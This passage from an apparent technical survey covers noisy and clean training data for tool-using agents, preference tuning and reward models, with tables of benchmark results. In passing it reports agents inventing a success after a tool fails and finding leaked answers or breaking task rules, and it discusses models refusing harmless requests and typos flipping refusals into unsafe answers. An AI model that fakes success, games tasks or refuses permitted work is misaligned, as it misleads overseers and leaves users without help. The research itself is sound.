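*AgentRobustBench* comes closer to changing only the cleanliness of the data. It used a public reinforcement learning recipe for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept the code and settings, and replaced about 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The alterations included typos, misleading tool descriptions and decoy tools. The resulting model scored 64.3% on clean tests, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on clean examples. It also recovered about 27% of the accuracy that the clean-trained model lost when tools returned errors, although its training had included no such errors.

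In that test, the first call always failed and a correct retry earned full marks, so a model that blindly repeated its calls would have looked robust. Amazon avoids this problem by separating faults that need a retry from those that need a switch. Training only on altered examples did no harm here, which conflicts with one finding from NoisyAgent. This may be because the tasks here were much shorter and the alterations milder.

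### Training on successes alone

Many tool-use datasets contain only successful runs. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on such a dataset with models trained on more than 50,000 runs that included failures and recoveries. They made these runs by inserting faults into existing ones and having GPT-5 write the recoveries. When a tool fails in use, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of 55 stored examples and follows the recovery advice in it. The table gives the percentage of failures from which each model recovered.

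| Model | Untrained | Successful runs only | PALADIN | PALADIN without the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 89.7 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 96.1 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 79.8 | 48.6 |

Training on successes alone improved recovery in three of the four models, more than doubling it for Llama, but made it slightly worse in Qwen. It also made all four less likely to invent a success after a tool failed. Gemma did so after 32% of failures, down from 71%. These results count against the idea that clean runs generally teach agents to ignore faults.

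Three models did much better still when trained on recoveries. For Llama, though, the whole advantage over training on successful runs came from the lookup. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools in the test and graded the results, so models may have scored higher partly for behaving as GPT-5 would.

### Which runs a filter should keep

A filter can remove every run that contains an error, or only the runs that end in failure. The difference is large in long tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong, 36% of 20-step runs (0.95²⁰) will contain no errors. The stricter filter would discard the other 64%, including every example of an agent noticing and fixing a mistake. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, warns that even keeping only successful runs can remove the steps that teach diagnosis, such as undoing a failed installation.

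*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares two kinds of training data for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 runs in which an agent repaired an earlier error, and another on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. Training on the recovery runs brought much larger gains. It raised error-recognition scores by 13 to 17 points over the model before training. It also helped when there was no earlier error to repair, raising the share of tasks solved within three tries from 9.2% to 24.5%. The agent still struggled to recover fully when it took over long after the error.

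This is better evidence than most because the amount and source of the data were the same. It shows that recovery runs are worth adding, but not that the successful runs did harm.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares two filters for runs in which agents trained other models. Selecting runs by how the agent behaved gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by outcome. The outcome filter led to improvements in eight of twelve settings, one more than the behaviour filter, but in two settings the agent never completed a training run. With so few settings, neither filter is clearly better.

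Some developers of training data now keep mistakes on purpose. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, discards runs in which more than half of the code blocks fail, but keeps a small share with local mistakes that the agent overcame. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) even allows some runs that failed overall, if they contain useful diagnosis or repair. It can also reject successful runs, since the agent may have found a leaked answer or broken the task's rules. It excludes runs in which the agent ignores feedback or repeats useless actions.

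Developers can also keep a mistake as context without training the model to repeat it, as Lauffer and colleagues did with coding agents. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, reports that this approach led to fewer errors than training on flawless expert runs. *ReTerm* (2026) describes having a stronger model continue a student model's failed attempts, then training the student on the continuations. About 10,000 continuations remained after filtering out those that failed the task's final check or repeated commands that had already failed.

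## Clean preference data and reward models

In preference data, the label that marks one of two responses as better can be wrong, the prompt can be messy, or both. Researchers have studied wrong labels in detail, but there is very little direct evidence on messy prompts.

### From comparisons to a training signal

A reward model gives each response a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

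P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training minimises −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the labelled response being better. Suppose a user types "wat wil the temprature be in lisbon tmrw". Response A gives the correct forecast of 24 °C, and response B says 42 °C. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, P is 0.73 when the label favours A, and the loss is 0.31. If an annotator marked B as better by mistake, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

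The wrong label also has a stronger effect on the scores. The slope of the loss is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. The slope is therefore 0.27 for the correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for the wrong one, which narrows it. If the gap were 3, the slopes would be 0.05 and 0.95, so a wrong label changes the scores most when the model is already confident and right.

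Random mistakes don't necessarily reverse the ranking. If 20% of the labels on pairs like this one are wrong, the gradients from the correct and wrong labels cancel out when P is 0.8, a gap of 1.39, so the model still prefers A. If 50% are wrong, the gap shrinks to zero. DPO uses the same loss, but its score for a response depends on how much more probable the response is under the model being trained than under the frozen copy.

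The misspelled prompt does not cause this damage because, as in instruction tuning, it is only context. If the label is correct, the pair trains the model to prefer the right forecast even when the prompt contains typos. The typos do harm only if they change the request or lead the annotator to misread it.

### How much harm wrong labels do

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often preference labels are wrong, which range from 19% to 37% for crowd workers and from 21% to 37% for reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real rates lower, at 5% to 20%. Such estimates depend on whose judgement counts as correct, especially when two responses are about equally good.

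Gao and colleagues controlled the rate of labelling errors by using an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the source of correct labels. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing helpful conversations. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter T5 model generated eight responses, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the T5 model on them with DPO. They then used the reward model to compare the T5 model's responses from before and after DPO.

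When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% wrong labels but was harmful at 50%. These results come from an old and very small model, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

Filtering helped only with some kinds of mistake. Gao and colleagues kept pairs whose scores were far apart, which works if most mistakes occur in pairs with similar scores. In one of their simulations, with 30% of labels wrong, a pair with a score gap of 0.5 had about a 38% chance of a wrong label, compared with 6% for a gap of 3. Removing pairs with small gaps improved the results in that case, even though it removed over half of the data. Filtering did not help when every label was equally likely to be wrong, and the strictest filters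 removed so much data that results got worse. The published formula for the filter also uses scores from the reward model that defined the correct labels, and a developer wouldn't have that model in practice.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and less on that of the rejected one. This suggests another reason why wrong labels matter, since a wrong label marks the worse response as preferred.

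### Training that tolerates wrong labels

If a developer knows the share of wrong labels, ε, a corrected loss can cancel their average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives this version for DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In the Lisbon example, the ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the wrong one. If ε is 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.020 with the correct label and 1.647 with the wrong one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the loss on clean data.

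The correction assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss in which that chance varies from pair to pair, and *RE-PO* (2025) describes a way to estimate whether each label is correct.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties. It measures how strongly the model being trained has come to favour the labelled winner and compares this with a running average. If the model favours the winner much more than average, the method uses the label as given. If the model favours the winner much less than average, the method mostly reverses the label. In between, the method gives more weight to a loss that discourages a strong preference either way. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the model's own preferences are unreliable at first.

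The table shows how four methods did when Cho and colleagues flipped some of the training labels for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The scores are win rates against a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels, so 50 is a draw.

| Method | Original labels | 5% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, which gives doubtful pairs less weight | 53.1 | 51.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
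| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO, which combines filtering with a modified loss | 58.8 | 55.6 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO lost little performance, but the test had only 80 prompts and one run per setting. Both methods scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, probably by chance. The comparison also leaves out ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much any method gained from its corrections. In a broader test of 57 combinations of models, datasets and benchmarks, PLC-DPO averaged 60.5, while ROPO averaged 46.7, below ordinary DPO.

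Methods like these could wrongly remove or relabel pairs with messy prompts. *PORT* (2026) describes Filtered DPO, which drops a pair if a reward model scores the two responses too close together. If the reward model handles typos poorly, it may give similar scores to good and bad answers to misspelled prompts. The filter would then remove more of those pairs, even correctly labeled ones. PLC-DPO could similarly reverse a correct label if the model misinterprets the prompt.

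Win rates also depend on the judge. On the same 80 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version of PLC-DPO had a win rate of 76.9% when a reward model judged the responses and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

### Reward models and small changes of wording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep the same preferences when the text changes slightly. They applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. For example, they simulated typos by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 30% of words, used Llama 3 70B to paraphrase the text, and imitated dictation by converting the text to speech and back.

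The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a reward model preferred the better response. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Original | Keyboard typos | Paraphrase | Speech and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 87 | 75 | 77 |
| QRM Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 81 | 65 | 72 |
| InternLM2 20B | 88 | 82 | 80 | 75 |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B | 83 | 66 | 68 | 71 |
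| Skywork-Critic Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 90 | 82 | 82 |

For most of these models, a fluent paraphrase did more damage than typos in almost a third of the words, possibly because the paraphrases changed the meaning or repaired a flaw in the worse response. Wu and colleagues did only small manual checks that the meaning stayed the same. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model still lost 17 points to typos, so reward models can't be assumed to tolerate them.

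These changes affected the prompt and both responses together, so the test can't separate trouble reading the prompt from trouble judging misspelled responses. In preference tuning, a reward model more often scores well-spelled responses to a misspelled prompt.

Regular data can also mislead a reward model. In RewardBench's maths questions, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under an "Answer" heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%. The model had apparently relied partly on the format to identify the correct solution.

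### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of scored responses, and added a paraphrase of each response. Their loss was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the prompt, y the response, s its score in the dataset and y′ the paraphrase. The second term penalises the model for scoring the response and its paraphrase differently, and α, set to 10, controls the size of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained without paraphrases. "Altered" is the average over the kinds of change that apply to each category.

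| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With paraphrases, original | With paraphrases, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The drop became smaller in every category, but the model also lost between 1.7 and 5.7 points on the original text. On safety, it did worse on both the original and the altered text, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because HelpSteer2 contains no safety examples. However, it contains no coding or maths either, and accuracy on altered reasoning questions still rose.

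Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less than the penalty. For chat, it reduced the drop from 15.3 points to 12.2, while the penalty reduced it to 7.9. The penalty also helped with changes other than paraphrases. On difficult chat, the drop caused by all other changes fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the drop caused by paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4.

The better reward model also led to better answers. Wu and colleagues had a chat model write 64 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick one. Llama 3 70B judged the choices and preferred those of the reward model trained with paraphrases in up to 59% of comparisons. Those choices still usually won when the two responses were nearly the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

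All of this variety was in the responses. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments, and they don't report the figures.

### Changing the prompts in preference data

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts, which the label experiments by Gao, Cho and their colleagues left unchanged. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference data built from either real users' prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M or synthetic prompts. The same model wrote the responses in both datasets, and they used a large NVIDIA reward model to choose the preferred responses and to score the results. They report win rates against the model before preference tuning, with 95% confidence intervals from three runs.

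| Training prompts | Real users' test prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

Preference data built from real prompts gave better results on other real prompts from the same log, while data built from synthetic prompts did slightly better on AlpacaEval. This suggests that preference data works best when its prompts resemble those the model will later receive. But the two sets of prompts could differ in topic, length and difficulty as well as spelling, and Sun and colleagues did not test degraded copies of the prompts. The model had also been instruction-tuned on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which may have favoured the real ones.

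The evidence on languages and dialects is no clearer, because Marchisio and colleagues changed the languages in the instruction and preference data together, and Ryan and colleagues didn't vary the dialects in the preference data.

A direct test would compare two models whose preference data differed only in whether the prompts contained typos. The result might differ from that of a similar test of instruction tuning, because preference tuning starts from a model that can already answer prompts. If that model handles typos well, adding them to the preference data may help little.

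### Refusals after typos and rewording

Developers also use preference tuning to teach models which requests to refuse. A small typo shouldn't change whether a model refuses if the meaning is still clear. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested several open models on harmful requests with ordinary typos and paraphrases. Some changes turned a refusal into an unsafe answer and others did the opposite, so an average refusal rate can hide how often a model's decision changed.

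Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with the typos. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 876 harmful prompts, keeping the wording fixed while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. It reports that the model's decision changed at least once over 20 runs for 32% of the prompts. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two runs with identical wording will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). To measure the effect of a typo, researchers need to run the prompt repeatedly with and without it and compare how often the model refuses each version.

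Harmless requests need the same test. Someone who asks how to "kill" a frozen computer program should get help however they phrase or spell the question. According to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), benchmarks for unnecessary refusals mainly test each prompt separately, so they can't show whether a slight rewording would change the answer. The paper instead tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent. A developer could also use such groups in preference data, marking the helpful answer as better for every wording of a harmless request and the refusal as better for every wording of a harmful one.
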